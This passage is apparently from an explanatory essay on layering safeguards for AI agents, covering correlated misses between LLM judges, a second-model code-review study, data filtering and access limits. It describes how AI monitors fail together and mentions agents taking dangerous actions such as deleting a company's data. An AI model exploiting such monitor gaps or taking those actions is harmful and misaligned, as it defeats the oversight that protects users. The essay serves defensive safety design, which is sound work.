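Some differences from driving favour AI safeguards. An agent can usually pause for a minute while other systems check its next step, whereas a car at 100 km/h must react in a fraction of a second. Pausing an agent is also normally safe, while a stopped car can block an ambulance. Many actions on a computer can be undone. Developers can save every case and run a new safeguard on all of them overnight, so they can count joint failures directly instead of driving millions of kilometres. A company can also suspend a user after several blocked attempts, which leaves the user fewer chances to find a gap.

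Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose results are among the most discouraging, point out that correlation shrinks the gain from another safeguard without eliminating it. In Yang's data, Claude Opus missed 10.9% of the dangerous actions and Haiku caught 43% of the ones Opus missed, so the second judge prevented 4.6 misses per 100 dangerous actions. Independent judges would have prevented twice as many, but the extra check is still worthwhile if it costs a few cents and a missed action could destroy a company's data.

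Adding a review by a second model can also catch more errors than having the first model review twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of the errors on average, while one review by that model plus one by a different company's model found 57%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small, and Song could not confirm the origin of all the data.

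Layers can differ from each other much more than two language models do, which is the strongest argument for using them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data gave more protection when combined with a safeguard that acts on the model's internal processing. Ghanem argues that conventional code checkers and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they do not learn from the same text as the model.

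Limits on access work in a similar way. If an agent has no password for the production database, it cannot use one to delete the data, even if its judges approve the deletion. Such a limit is close to the simple, possibly perfect channel that Littlewood and Rushby proposed. But it protects only against harms that someone thought to rule out, and an agent needs some access to be useful.

The amount of protection needed depends on the harm. For common, reversible mistakes, a second check that catches half of what the first missed may be enough, even if the two are correlated. If the target is one failure in a million, no number of similar checks will reach it. When nine AI judges are worth only two independent votes, a developer has reason to spend the money for the other seven on a different kind of safeguard, then test all the safeguards together on the same cases.
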